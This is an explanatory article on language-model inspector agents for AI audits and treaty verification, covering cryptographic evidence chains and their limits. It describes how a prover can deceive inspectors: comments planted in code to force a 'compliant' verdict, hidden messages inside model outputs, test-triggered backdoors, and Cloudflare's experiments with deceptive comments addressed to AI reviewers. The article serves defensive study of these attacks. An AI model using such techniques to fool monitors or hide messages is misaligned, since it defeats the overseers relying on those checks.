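# Prompt injection, steganography and backdoors in AI compliance inspection by language models

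## Why overseers want language models as inspectors

An inspector agent is a language model, usually with tools for opening and searching files, that checks an AI developer's code, data or logs against a rule and returns a short verdict, such as true, false or unsure. Outsiders see the verdict but not the material. Researchers have proposed using inspector agents to audit AI companies and to verify agreements about AI between rival states. In either setting, the inspected party may have a motive to deceive the inspector, and it could use some tricks that would not work on a human reader.

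Suppose two rival states have agreed to stop developing new training algorithms for the most capable AI systems. A lab in one of them submits a large training run to a data centre that both states monitor. The other state needs to know whether the lab's code contains a banned training method, but the lab won't show its code. This is reasonable, because the files that would reveal a violation also contain legitimate techniques that a competitor or a foreign government could copy.

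Counting chips would not reveal all banned research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s (a common data-centre chip) provide. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of that size, so a developer could work out a banned method in secret. But to train a large model with that method, the developer would want to use the large monitored machines, where the method would have to appear in the submitted code.

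The lab in this story is the prover, the party whose AI work is under inspection and who wants to show that it complied. The foreign state is the verifier, the party who wants to know whether the prover complied. Baker, Kulp and colleagues took both terms from computer security in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. Their prover can be a private company or a whole government. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working draft by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher also works, assumes the worst case of a government colluding with all its domestic companies. Cankaya considers even that prover a covert adversary, meaning that it will cheat only if it expects to escape detection. Because a single exposed attempt would ruin its plan, it can't keep trying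 the way an openly hostile attacker can.

### Rules about quantities and rules about meaning

Some rules concern quantities, such as how much computing a training run used, or whether a machine was training a model or only running one. Others are semantic and concern what people used a model for, what kind of data it was trained on, or whether it reasons in text that humans can follow. Cankaya makes roughly this distinction, and the draft's sample agreement between the United States and China contains several semantic rules, including a duty to keep models' written reasoning readable to supervisors and a ban on using AI for fraud or covert influence campaigns.

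Measuring total computing power reveals little about compliance with such rules. Cankaya considers an approved model doing forbidden work the hardest violation to defend against. The same model may write a thousand tourist brochures one day and a thousand scam letters the next, on the same chips and with much the same power draw, so telling them apart requires reading the text.

Conventional software can do part of this reading. Internet platforms have run moderation programs for decades, but keyword and pattern matching can fail when an opponent words text to avoid them. Baker and colleagues point out that a hard-coded test also takes a good deal of foresight, because whoever writes it has to specify the whole analysis in advance. Such a test works well for checking whether a deployed model appears on an approved list, which is a mechanical comparison. But a banned training method has no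 fixed signature. An unfamiliar optimiser (the part of training code that adjusts a model's weights, its internal numbers) could be a prohibited invention, a published algorithm under another name, or a mistake. To tell which, the inspector has to work out what the code does and know what researchers had already published.

Negotiators can sometimes replace a semantic rule with a numerical one. Scher suggests that an agreement might cap code at 5% of a model's training data, and also cap the model's scores on tests of research skill, to keep anyone from building AI that can do AI research. Someone would still have to decide which data counts as code, and Baker and colleagues warn that technical thresholds may fail to capture the policy goal behind them. Semantic rules come closer to the goal but lead to more disputed cases. An inspector applying a semantic rule can give a false clear, which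 is a verdict of "compliant" on material that breaks the rule, or a false alarm, which is a verdict of "violation" on material that follows it.

### Volume, secrecy and second readings

The older answer to this problem is to use human inspectors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes international inspectors who visit a developer, review its code and confirm that it runs only what the authorities have approved. The inspectors would need specialised knowledge of AI, and a developer could still evade them by concealing code or finishing the work in an unregistered organisation. Scher lists resident auditors as one option and notes a precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

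AI development produces far more material for inspectors to read than a power plant does. Cankaya expects a verification system to screen millions of workloads a day, even if the verifier samples only a small fraction of what the chips do. There are also few people qualified to read this material. Scher estimates that the researchers relevant to frontier development number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and anyone able to recognise a new training method in someone else's code would have to come from much the same pool.

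Confidentiality is the argument for AI inspectors that matters most to the prover. Baker and colleagues observe that an AI auditor's memory can be wiped after it has read a lab's code. For human auditors they can offer only awkward substitutes, such as restricting how much each person sees of the intermediate results or, at the extreme, physically isolating volunteers. Like a human auditor, and unlike a fixed program, an AI auditor can also design new tests in response to what it finds. The inspector model must itself be kept secret from the prover, who could otherwise test disguises against it until one worked. A model that could send free-form reports to a foreign government would leak as much as a spy, so the confidentiality argument holds only if the model works inside a sealed environment that lets out little more than the verdict.

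A verifier could also reread the same records years later with better software. In Cankaya's design, the prover stores the records and the verifier holds cryptographic fingerprints of them, which would expose any later alteration. A cheat therefore has to fool today's inspector and also guess what future inspectors will notice. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that the prospect of later analysis of stored programs might deter a long-running violation, even if the prover knows that present checks are unreliable. This argument is weaker for quick violations, because proof that arrives three years later would not undo a decisive lead gained in a few months.

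### Proposals for agreements between states

Early proposals mentioned AI inspectors cautiously. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility that an AI system trusted by both sides could check complex properties of a model in zero knowledge, so that the verifier would learn only whether each property holds. The idea depends on favourable developments in AI technology.

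Baker and colleagues use the word "inspector" for a trained model that examines a prover's code and data to judge whether they look as expected and to search for malicious features. They list this alongside other checks, such as comparing a dataset's statistics with those of normal data, tracing data to its origin, and proving mathematically that code behaves in a certain way. They class all of these as supplements, because validating code and data cannot complete any of their verification goals alone but can strengthen methods that do, such as re-running part of a declared computation. In July 2025, they thought it was unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough to serve as auditors.

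A year later Scher gives the idea a much larger role in a catalogue of 28 mechanisms for verifying limits on AI research. The catalogue sorts the mechanisms in each group by priority, and "AI-assisted code review for compliance" comes first in the group for organisations that have declared themselves to the authorities. An AI would screen all production and research code at such an organisation, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents. It might output only findings that bear on compliance, for example that a piece of code implements a novel training algorithm and so counts as restricted research. People would review a case only after the AI had flagged it.

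Scher attaches four conditions. Outside inspectors must be able to confirm that the right review happens every time it should. The reviewing AI must be hard to jailbreak, meaning hard to talk out of its instructions with a cleverly written input. It must not try to sabotage the verification itself, and it must be good at the work. There is encouraging evidence on the last condition, since AI code reviewers are already spreading through the software industry and Scher thinks some of them could be adapted. But the companies that buy these reviewers want the bugs found, so commercial success doesn't show how a reviewer would cope with a prover that wants it to miss something. Code review also can't cover code that the reviewer never receives, so it doesn't help with secret data centres, which Scher names as the hardest problem for verifying limits on research.

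Cankaya's draft supplies the surrounding machinery and leaves the choice of inspection software open. It lists three pieces of earlier work, which differ a good deal in how closely they match the task:

- Hausenloy and Li built an inspector from Anthropic's model Claude that reads a record of machine activity and returns a verdict, a confidence level and the signals behind it. Their demonstration told training from ordinary use, and estimated model size, from readings such as power, memory and temperature. By Cankaya's own division these are quantitative questions, so the demonstration leaves semantic judgement untested.
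- Clio, a tool that Anthropic runs on its customers' conversations, does analyse meaning, and only high-level summaries reach the staff. Here, however, a company is examining its own service, and it has deliberately kept Clio's output away from automatic enforcement.
- Agentic Witnessing is the closest match: a protocol in which a language model reads private files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error.

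In the draft's open questions, Cankaya writes that inspectors still need to resist prompt injection and keep false alarms low, and asks whether they will gain as much from progress in AI as the systems they inspect. Inspectors don't have to be perfect, since a sufficient chance of detection may be enough against a covert adversary.

### Company audits as the nearer use

An audit of a single company needs no treaty. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts verify the safety and security claims of leading AI developers, with deep access to non-public information. They argue that publishing everything would not work, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. For material too sensitive to share even with the auditors, they suggest AI-powered summaries or analyses, in which the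 AI would in effect act as an inspector.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill whose full title includes the words "Independent Evaluation", was introduced in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the bill and an October 2026 Reuters story about the industry's call for independent reviews and the fight behind it over what becomes public. Cost is also a reason to automate audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and the most demanding kind costs several million dollars a year. They expect automation to lower these costs unless auditors spend the savings on more computing.

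Most company audits would face a less determined opponent than a treaty inspection. The paper sets out four levels of assurance. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors take much of what the company tells them at face value. At level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, they gather their own evidence over several months but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Only level 4 is meant to hold against a well-funded and determined cheat, and the paper suggests it for purposes such as verifying cooperation between the United States and China. In January 2026 the paper described level 4 as infeasible and gave late 2027 as a guess for when it could become feasible if serious investment began soon. An inspector agent that does well in a level 2 audit will have shown that it can find carelessness, but not that it can withstand a prover who has studied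 it.

### Three ways to deceive an inspector agent

In indirect prompt injection, the form that matters for inspection, the prover places text in the inspected material to change what the model does or concludes. A job applicant does the same by adding a line of white type to a CV, invisible to the recruiter, that instructs the screening software to rank the applicant first. The lab in the opening case could leave its banned method in plain view and add a comment stating that the verifier's staff had already approved the file. If the model accepts the comment as true, the result is a false clear on a violation that any competent human would have spotted.

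Steganography hides a message inside ordinary-looking content so that an observer does not notice it. For example, a prisoner might write home about the weather in lines whose first letters spell out a time and a place. Suppose the agreement lets the lab keep serving an approved model to customers, and an inspector agent reads the logs. A model trained for the purpose could give passable cooking advice whose choice of words carries the results of forbidden research to a confederate. Even an inspector immune to prompt injection might find nothing, because each sentence it reads is innocuous.

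A backdoor is a hidden function in a program or model that activates only when a secret trigger is present, like an extra code that an installer has programmed into an electronic door lock. The lock passes all the owner's tests because the owner never types that code. Baker and colleagues describe a variant triggered by the test itself, in which the prover's code swaps in a safer model whenever a safety-related question arrives.

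Because of these differences, a second reading can catch some attacks more easily than others. A later inspector that better resists injected text can reread the lab's file and reverse the verdict, and better statistical methods may one day reveal a hidden message in stored logs. But a backdoor that has never been triggered leaves no trace in the logs, so the inspector has to recognise it in the stored code or the model's weights.

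## How an automated inspection works, from sealed evidence to verdict

Each of these deceptions has to get past a series of checks, most of which do not involve a language model. Suppose a customer asks the lab's approved model, running in the monitored data centre, how to braise leeks. The verifier wants to confirm that the approved model answered and that the agreement permits the exchange, but it is not allowed to read the exchange.

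### One exchange, from the cable to the verdict

Cankaya's draft describes such a request from start to finish. A device called a network tap sits on the cable that carries the question in and the answer out. The tap copies the traffic in small groups of packets and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, for each group. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one comma in the file gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to construct a second file with the same hash.

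This makes a hash useful as a commitment. The lab gives the verifier the hash today and keeps the text. When the lab later produces the text, the verifier's computers can hash it again and detect a change of even one character. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that the contents must also be hard to guess. If a file could hold only "yes" or "no", the verifier could hash both words and see which one matched.

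The lab needs to know that the tap sends out only hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a passive optical splitter, a piece of glass fibre that sends the same light to two places. The lab receives an exact copy of whatever the tap transmits, computes the hashes from its own record of the traffic, and compares the two. This is still a design, and the paper estimates that developing a demonstration device would cost roughly as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

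The tap can't tell where one message ends and the next begins, so the lab also writes a manifest, a running list of what it says each stretch of traffic contained. Later, perhaps years later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the lab to account for them. The lab sends the matching plaintext, the manifest entries and the settings needed to repeat the computation into a closed group of computers inside its own data centre. Those computers then go through four steps:

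1. They hash the plaintext. If it is missing or does not match, the lab has failed the challenge outright.
2. They reassemble the question and the answer, and compare them with the manifest.
3. They replay the exchange, running the declared model on the declared question to see whether it gives the recorded answer. A mismatch could mean a false declaration or a technical fault, so it leads to an investigation.
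4. An inspector agent, or some other screening program, reads the exchange and decides whether the agreement permits it.

At the end of the inspection, the computers by default release only the challenged hashes if everything is in order. If it is not, they might point to the hashes of the suspicious data. A computer can settle the first three steps by comparison, but the fourth requires judgement and is the only one that persuasive wording can influence.

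### Three parties and a chain of hashes

Cryptographers have long had ways for two parties to compute something from private data without showing it to each other. These methods suit exact conditions, such as whether two numbers match. Running a language model with them is extremely slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites overheads of hundreds of seconds for each token (a word or word fragment) the model produces. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) argued that a capable model could instead act as a trusted go-between, provided that it keeps no memory and its inputs and outputs are strictly limited.

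In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) built a prototype along these lines. The prover keeps its files on its own machine, and the verifier sends questions from another. The inspector agent, which Rowstron calls the auditor, sits between them. It runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a processor that hides its memory even from the machine's owner and can prove which program it is running.

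The method of proof is called remote attestation. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the result with a secret key in the hardware. Duddu and He write this, in essence, as

σ = Sign(hash(code), nonce)

where σ is the signed statement and the nonce is a random number that the verifier has just chosen, which stops anyone from passing off an old statement as a new one. The verifier checks the signature with a public key and compares the hash with that of the program it expected to find.

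An audit in Rowstron's system begins with a signed ticket from the prover. The ticket limits how many questions the verifier may ask (40 in the paper's example) and how many times the inspector may consult the files for each question (50). The prover then hashes every file, lists each name beside its hash, and hashes the list as well. The inspector receives the list before the first question. From then on, the prover can't swap a file for a cleaner version, because the inspector hashes every file it opens and aborts the audit if the hash doesn't match the one on the list.

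The verifier has a language model of its own, which breaks a broad question into small true-or-false ones and chooses each in the light of the previous answer. To answer them, the inspector can call three tools on the prover's machine: one reads a file, one lists the files in a folder, and one searches the whole collection. Both sides record every request and reply in a hash chain:

Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁ ‖ qᵢ ‖ aᵢ)

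Here qᵢ is the inspector's i-th request, aᵢ is the prover's reply, and the double bar joins the pieces end to end. The first link, H₀, is a hash of the ticket and the file list's hash. Since each link is computed from the one before it, altering the third reply would change every link from the third onwards. The prover and the inspector sign the chain as it grows, so neither can later claim that the inspector saw something else.

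When the inspector reaches a conclusion, ordinary code checks that its answer is "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The prover countersigns, and the inspector issues a certificate to the verifier, who never learns the reasons. Both sides also receive a full log of the inspector's reasoning, but only the prover can decrypt it. The prover might want to produce it in court, for example.

Rowstron used two formal verification tools to check this message exchange against a hypothetical prover that offers the inspector two versions of the same file. The proofs show that a verifier who accepts a verdict always has a record that commits to everything the inspector read, including any instruction the prover planted. They do not show that the inspector would ignore such an instruction.

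### What forty answers can reveal

The four-word limit keeps the inspector from sending out free-form reports, but a dishonest verifier could still read out a secret piece by piece, asking whether the first bit of an encryption key is 1, then the second, and so on. Rowstron therefore calculates the most that a session can reveal. An answer with four possible values carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, so 40 answers carry at most

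40 × 2 = 80 bits.

That is too little to reconstruct a 256-bit key, let alone a model's weights.

The bound limits how much information leaves, but some bits are far more valuable than others. If the verifier asks whether the lab's training code uses a particular unpublished technique, a single "true" may tell a competitor what it wanted to know. Rowstron suggests that the prover could approve each question in advance. The bound also covers only one session, so a verifier who returned every month could collect another 80 bits each time. Nor does it cover timing, and a slow answer may hint at how much the inspector had to read. Rowstron proposes making every answer take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not build this. At 20 minutes each, 40 questions would take more than 13 hours.

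### A trial on 21 published codebases

Rowstron tested the system on the public code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. For each paper, the verifier had to determine whether the code implemented the paper, whether it had produced the paper's results, whether it was complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. An audit took between 20 and 85 minutes. Seven audits needed more than 40 questions, with a maximum of 54. If each audit counts as one session, a 40-question budget would have cut those seven short, and a budget of 54 would have raised the leakage bound to 108 bits.

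On the first two questions, which compare the code with the paper, the verifier answered yes in 37 of 42 cases. Rowstron read the other five verdicts and thought they looked correct. The published code for one scheduling system, for example, lacked the Linux kernel changes that its paper described. To check that the verifier did not approve everything it saw, Rowstron then gave it a wrong paper for each codebase, picked at random from the same set, and it answered no in all 42 cases.

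The test was also easy because a random paper describes a completely different system, whereas a lab that breaks an agreement might submit code that differs from permitted code by only a few lines. The best evidence on small differences comes from the audit that Rowstron ran on the project's own code. An early draft of the paper described limits on the number of questions, but the program did not yet have these limits, and the system detected the omission. This was a single case, and nobody had tried to hide the gap.

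The control also happened to test consistency. The last three matters concern only the code, which was the same in both runs, yet 18 of the 63 answers on them changed, or 29%. Rowstron's figure of less than 20% is correct as a share of all 105 answers in a run. For five codebases, the verdict on the cryptography switched between yes and no. Rowstron thought the verdicts that changed were mostly borderline. Some of the variation may also come from the verifier's model, which plans its questions anew each time.

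In a more basic mistake, the system passed a codebase called StreamBox as complete, although its source files were empty shells. The system had reported in the same audit that StreamBox did not implement its paper, but it carries nothing over from one question to the next. The error came to light when Rowstron used Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant, to review the answers, with full access to the code, the papers and the verdicts. Gemini CLI disagreed with 11 of the 105 answers, all on the last three matters. It ran on the same Gemini 3 Pro model as the inspector, so the two may make the same mistakes, and their agreement on the other 94 answers is weaker evidence than a human check would be. Rowstron did not check every verdict by hand.

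Nobody in this trial was trying to cheat, and Rowstron reports no test on a repository with planted instructions, even though he identifies them as the prover's only route of attack and concedes that the inspector can't avoid reading them. He relies instead on the threat that the signed record would later expose the prover. The results therefore show how well the system reads honest code but show little about how well it resists a hostile prover.

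Rowstron also emulated the sealed hardware, including the trusted execution environment and its attestation, because the test computer's processor lacked the necessary features. The inspector program sent what it read to a remote Gemini model, using an account key that the prover supplies. Even a genuine attestation would therefore have covered only the small program in the sealed region, not the remote model that did the analysis. Rowstron describes running a smaller open model inside the sealed region instead, and expects providers to offer sealed versions of their best models soon, but the evaluation covers neither option.

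### Agreeing on the questions in advance

Agentic Witnessing lets the verifier write its questions during the inspection. In another design, which exists as an open-source prototype, both parties agree on the whole procedure first. They draw up a plan, an ordered list of steps, and both sign its exact text. Each step is either a prompt for a named open model or a short Python program. The parties then send their private data to the sealed region, which runs only the signed plan.

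In the prototype's worked example, a user uploads a batch of her conversations with a chatbot, and an AI company may ask only what share of them concerns work. One step checks that the company's question falls within the agreed scope, another classifies the conversations, and the last applies privacy rules before releasing the totals. Unlike Rowstron's trial, the prototype runs in real sealed hardware, but its public demonstration lets any visitor sign in as either party, and no determined opponent has tried to break it.

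A signed plan gives the prover more control but takes away the verifier's freedom to follow up a suspicious answer. It also lets the prover test disguises beforehand, since the prover knows the inspector's instructions and can download the open model. Agentic Witnessing has much the same weakness, since Rowstron would publish the inspector's code so that both sides can trust it.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, makes the opposite choice for a funding agency that uses a language model to score research proposals. The agency publishes hashes of its model and scoring rules but keeps the originals secret. Outside auditors can confirm that the agency used the declared versions, while applicants can't tailor their proposals to the model or rules. An AI lab risks more than a grant applicant does when it gives its files to a program it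 isn't allowed to read, although a hard limit on the program's output would cap the damage.

### Computers that check one another

The designs so far depend on a chip that both sides trust. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the secret signing keys from current chips by tapping the connection to their memory, using less than $1,000 of equipment. Anyone with such a key can forge attestations. Imamura therefore advises against letting either party host the machine and recommends a neutral company with no motive to cheat, such as a cloud provider.

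Two rival states may not find a host that both consider neutral. Cankaya also doubts that they could ever agree on a chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the traces of other elements in its silicon, which leaves the layout intact and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust but, according to Cankaya, succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

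The draft proposes putting at least three groups of computers in the closed environment, each from a different supply chain. The prover trusts one group, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Optical splitters send the same evidence to every group. Each group carries out the whole inspection, and a result leaves the environment only if all their outputs match. If the outputs differ, the parties investigate.

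The prover also controls a gateway that receives the outgoing message and retransmits it, which removes any signal hidden in its timing or in the light itself. Another splitter returns a copy to the verifier's computer, which can confirm that the gateway has not changed the message. Both sides need to inspect only passive optical components, which contain no computing logic.

One precedent is CIVET, a system designed for nuclear inspections that analyses radiation readings from a warhead and shows the inspectors only a go or no-go result. A language model's verdict is harder to cross-check than a radiation reading. Cankaya requires the groups' outputs to be identical. If all three groups run the same inspector model with the same arithmetic, they will agree, but a planted instruction that fools one model will fool them all. If they run different models, the prover has to fool each of them,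 but disagreements over honest borderline cases, like those in Rowstron's trial, will set off investigations. Frequent disagreements would also threaten secrecy, because a computer rigged to give wrong answers can leak one bit with each of them. The draft says the parties would have to agree in advance on how many such faults to tolerate.

### What an attestation proves

According to Bicakci, an attested evaluation shows only that the declared model applied the declared rules to the declared input and that nobody altered the output afterwards. It does not show that the model decided well, and a badly trained model can produce attestations as valid as a good one's. *AI Identity* (2026) makes a similar point about sealed hardware in general, which will run whatever code it receives.

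An attestation also doesn't show that the prover submitted the right material. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather report. Trusted hardware can prove that a program fetched the report from a particular website, but not that the report was correct. In Agentic Witnessing, the prover chooses the files and compiles the list of their hashes, so a lab could leave its banned method out. Cankaya's draft is stronger here, because the hashes come from a tap on the cable and the lab can't choose which traffic to commit to.

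Imamura narrows the gap for software by linking two sealed programs. One compiles the source code and issues a certificate that ties the hash of the source to the hash of the compiled program. The other audits the source and issues a certificate that ties its findings to the same source hash. By matching the certificates, the verifier can tell that the running program came from the code that passed the audit, without seeing the program or the code. Imamura's prototype implements the audit half on real Intel hardware, but runs a conventional security scanner instead of a language model.

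A developer could also run an audit many times and show the verifier only the favourable certificates. Imamura proposes that the verifier prescribe the audit's settings in advance. That may be enough for a scanner that gives the same result every time. With a language model whose verdicts vary from run to run, the verifier would also need to know how many times the developer ran the audit.

### Where the prover's text reaches the model

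Hashes reveal any change to the evidence after it is sealed, but they don't restrict its wording. Across these designs, text that the prover wrote or selected can reach the inspector model by six routes.

| Text from the prover | Route to the model | What the cryptographic record settles |
|---|---|---|
| File contents, including comments and documentation | The read tool in Agentic Witnessing, or the data sent to a signed plan | In Agentic Witnessing, that the file has not changed since the audit began |
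| File and folder names | The list tool | That the names match the list made at the start |
| Search results | The search tool, which uses the prover's own index | Which passages the prover returned, but not whether it left any out |
| Logged conversations | The plaintext that the lab supplies after a challenge | That this text crossed the cable |
| Manifest entries and settings | The same challenge, if the inspector sees them | Nothing until the computers compare them with the traffic and the replay |
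| The wording of a signed plan | The inspector's own instructions | That both parties agreed to it |

A prover could conceal a banned method by hiding the file that contains it from the inspector's search tool. Rowstron argues that hiding a file this way risks exposure, because the inspector may later open it, realise that it should have appeared in the results, and stop the audit. This reasoning works for a file of planted instructions, which have no effect unless the inspector reads them. But a prover with a banned method to hide would prefer that the inspector never opened the file, and a limit of 50 requests per question makes that more likely in a large codebase.

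Logged conversations also contain text written by customers, some of whom could be working with the lab. Whoever wrote it, the text reaches the model alongside the inspector's instructions. In Bicakci's system, a program first strips hidden text from the proposal and records a hash of the file before and after. It then joins the agency's instructions, the scoring rules, a separator and the cleaned proposal into a single input for the model. An auditor can later use the hashes to confirm what went into that input, but the model still has to distinguish the agency's instructions from the applicant's text.

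## How inspected material can mislead the inspector

A database can keep instructions and data apart. When a customer types a name into a web form, well-written software sends the name to the database through a separate channel, and the database stores it as a name even if it looks like a command. A language model has no separate channel. Software joins the inspector's instructions, the rule and the inspected files into one sequence of tokens, and the model processes the whole sequence in the same way. It then computes a probability for each token that could come next. For an inspector agent, the quantity that matters is

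P(verdict | instructions ‖ rule ‖ evidence)

where the double bar again joins the pieces end to end. The prover controls the evidence, so it can look for wording that makes "compliant" the likeliest verdict while the violation stays in the file.

Developers use special marker tokens to separate the instructions from the other text, and train the model to follow the instructions and treat the rest as material to work on. This makes the model much less likely to obey a command in a file, but can't rule that out, because the markers are only more tokens in the sequence and the model has learned from examples how to respond to them.

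Developers cannot stop the evidence from influencing the inspector, because its verdict has to depend on what it reads. If a comment in the lab's training code describes the next function as an optimiser published in 2014, the inspector should use that as a clue and check it. If the comment instead claims that the verifier's staff approved the function last week, the inspector should disregard it or become suspicious. Both comments are plain English sentences in the same part of the same file, so no simple filter can separate them. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

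### Why inspection is a hard case

Most research on indirect prompt injection concerns assistants that work for a user. In a typical attack, a stranger sends the user an email with hidden instructions for the assistant to forward the user's private messages. The user can limit the damage by telling the assistant to skip mail from strangers or by requiring permission before it sends anything, but neither precaution helps a verifier much.

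As Rowstron concedes, an inspector can't skip the hostile material, because that is what it has to inspect. The lab being judged also wrote the material. An email attacker usually controls one message among hundreds, but the lab controls every file it submits and can make the files support one another. A lab that describes a banned method as a standard optimiser in a comment can repeat that description in the documentation and tests.

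If the inspector runs on an open model, the lab can also test its comments on its own copy beforehand, asking the questions it expects and revising the comments until the copy gives a favorable verdict.

Repeated attempts can be worth a great deal. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6. When the model was operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate had reached 78.6%. If every attempt had the same independent chance, ten would have been enough to reach

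1 − (1 − 0.178)¹⁰ ≈ 86%.

Some targets must therefore have resisted almost any number of attempts, while others gave way quickly. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. A covert adversary would not risk 200 attempts on the real inspector, but it could fail repeatedly on a private copy without consequences.

If the verifier keeps the model secret, the prover has to practise its attacks on other models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful attacks from a public competition against every model in it. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition. But the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Practising on a weak model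 is therefore poor preparation for attacking a strong one, but an attack that beats the strongest model the prover can rent may work on many others. Secrecy protects an inspector best if its model is at least as robust as any the prover can rent.

Restricting the output doesn't solve the problem either. Blocking outgoing mail stops an email thief, who needs the assistant to send something, but the lab needs only one wrong word from the inspector, and a filter that allows four words will let it through.

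A one-word answer can hide signs of an attack. In the competition, most scenarios required attackers to trigger a harmful action and keep it out of the reply the user would see. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply met the further conditions in only about half of those, so the overall success rate was 8.5%. An inspector that may answer only "true" cannot mention anything odd. In Agentic Witnessing, the log of the inspector's reasoning might contain a warning, but only the prover can decrypt the log.

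### Four kinds of failure

With a changed verdict, the inspector reads the material that breaks the rule but still reports compliance because other text has swayed it. In a similar case from academic publishing, Nikkei Asia reported in July 2025 that it had found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The authors, who worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, had used white type or tiny letters to hide requests for a favourable review. As in a compliance inspection, the people being judged had written the text and stood to gain from a good verdict. One co-author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who leave the work to AI. The discovery shows that some professionals will try this despite the risk to their reputations, but it doesn't show how often it worked.

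Planted text can also hijack the inspector's tools. It might send the inspector to irrelevant folders until the inspector runs out of requests, or persuade it to run a program. In 2026, the AI Now Institute showed that when coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI were asked to review a software library's security, text in the library could lead them to run an attacker's program on the reviewer's computer. The inspector in Agentic Witnessing can only read, list and search files, so a hijack could misdirect it but not make it run the lab's code. An inspector that tested code by running it would get better evidence but take on more risk.

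In a diluted search, the material contains a violation, but the inspector fails to notice it among everything else. The prover may only have to include several large software libraries, perhaps for honest reasons, without planting an instruction or lying. This weakens the deterrent that Rowstron relies on, because a signed record of a very large codebase proves little about intent and lacks the strong evidence of cheating that a planted command would provide.

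Finally, the inspector can return garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. If the surrounding software treats a missing verdict as a pass, the prover gets a false clear without persuading the model of anything. If the software treats it as a violation, it would punish honest labs whose files happen to confuse the model. Agentic Witnessing has an "error" answer for such cases, but each error still uses up one of the verifier's 40 questions.

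### Cloudflare's test of deceptive comments

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs customers' small programs on its own servers and uses language models to help check them for abuse. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes an attempt to deceive these checks. The company's threat researchers discovered it in March 2026 while tracking a surge in scripts that turned the service into a proxy, a relay for other people's internet traffic. One script contained thousands of lines of repetitive comments, which a computer ignores when it runs a program. The comments addressed AI reviewers in several languages and were designed to pass the code off as safe.

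The researchers first tried the trick on snippets of roughly 1,500 words, using 2,700 calls to language models. It mostly backfired, because heavy use of safety claims made most of the cheaper models more likely to flag the snippets. They then ran a larger experiment on 100 scripts they had already confirmed as malicious or abusive. They scattered deceptive comments through the scripts, in numbers ranging from one to more than 1,000, and used 18,400 calls to have seven models classify the results. The researchers don't name the models but divide them into frontier models and faster, cheaper ones.

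| Scripts | Share that the models flagged as malicious |
|---|---|
| Without added comments, average across models | 67.3% |
| With comments making up less than 1% of the file | 53.3% |
| With comments making up more than 25% of the file | 99% |
| Files under 500 KB | Nearly 100% |
| Files over 3 MB | 12–18% |

Cloudflare concludes that a few comments in a large file can make a model slightly more likely to clear malicious code, while a large number of comments exposes the attack. The percentages probably exaggerate both effects, because the same number of comments makes up a smaller share of a longer file. The group with less than 1% comments must therefore skew towards long files, and the models missed most of the malicious code in the longest files whether or not anyone had added comments. Some of the fall in detection from 67.3% to 53.3% is likely to be an effect of length. The group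 with more than 25% comments probably consists largely of short scripts, which the models nearly always caught anyway. In one comparison of files of similar size, adding 20 comments raised detection by 4.9 percentage points.

The results for individual models are better evidence. One of the cheaper models flagged 90% of the scripts without added comments but only 67% when they contained as few as 20. Another cheap model treated large numbers of comments as a sign of fraud and flagged 91% of scripts with 1,000 of them. A third flagged fewer scripts once the researchers added comments, no matter how many they added. Small numbers of comments had little effect on one frontier model, and its detection rate rose from 67% to 76% at 1,000 comments. The author of the script with thousands of lines had probably added too many, and a prover able to test the script beforehand would have found that out.

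The language of the comments also affected the models' judgments, although it doesn't change what the code does. Russian comments raised one model's detection rate by 14 percentage points, and two frontier models flagged scripts with Chinese or Arabic comments more often than those with English ones. Some models more readily accepted comments in Estonian. Such biases would be a problem in a treaty between states whose programmers write in different languages, because compliant code from one side might trigger more false alarms.

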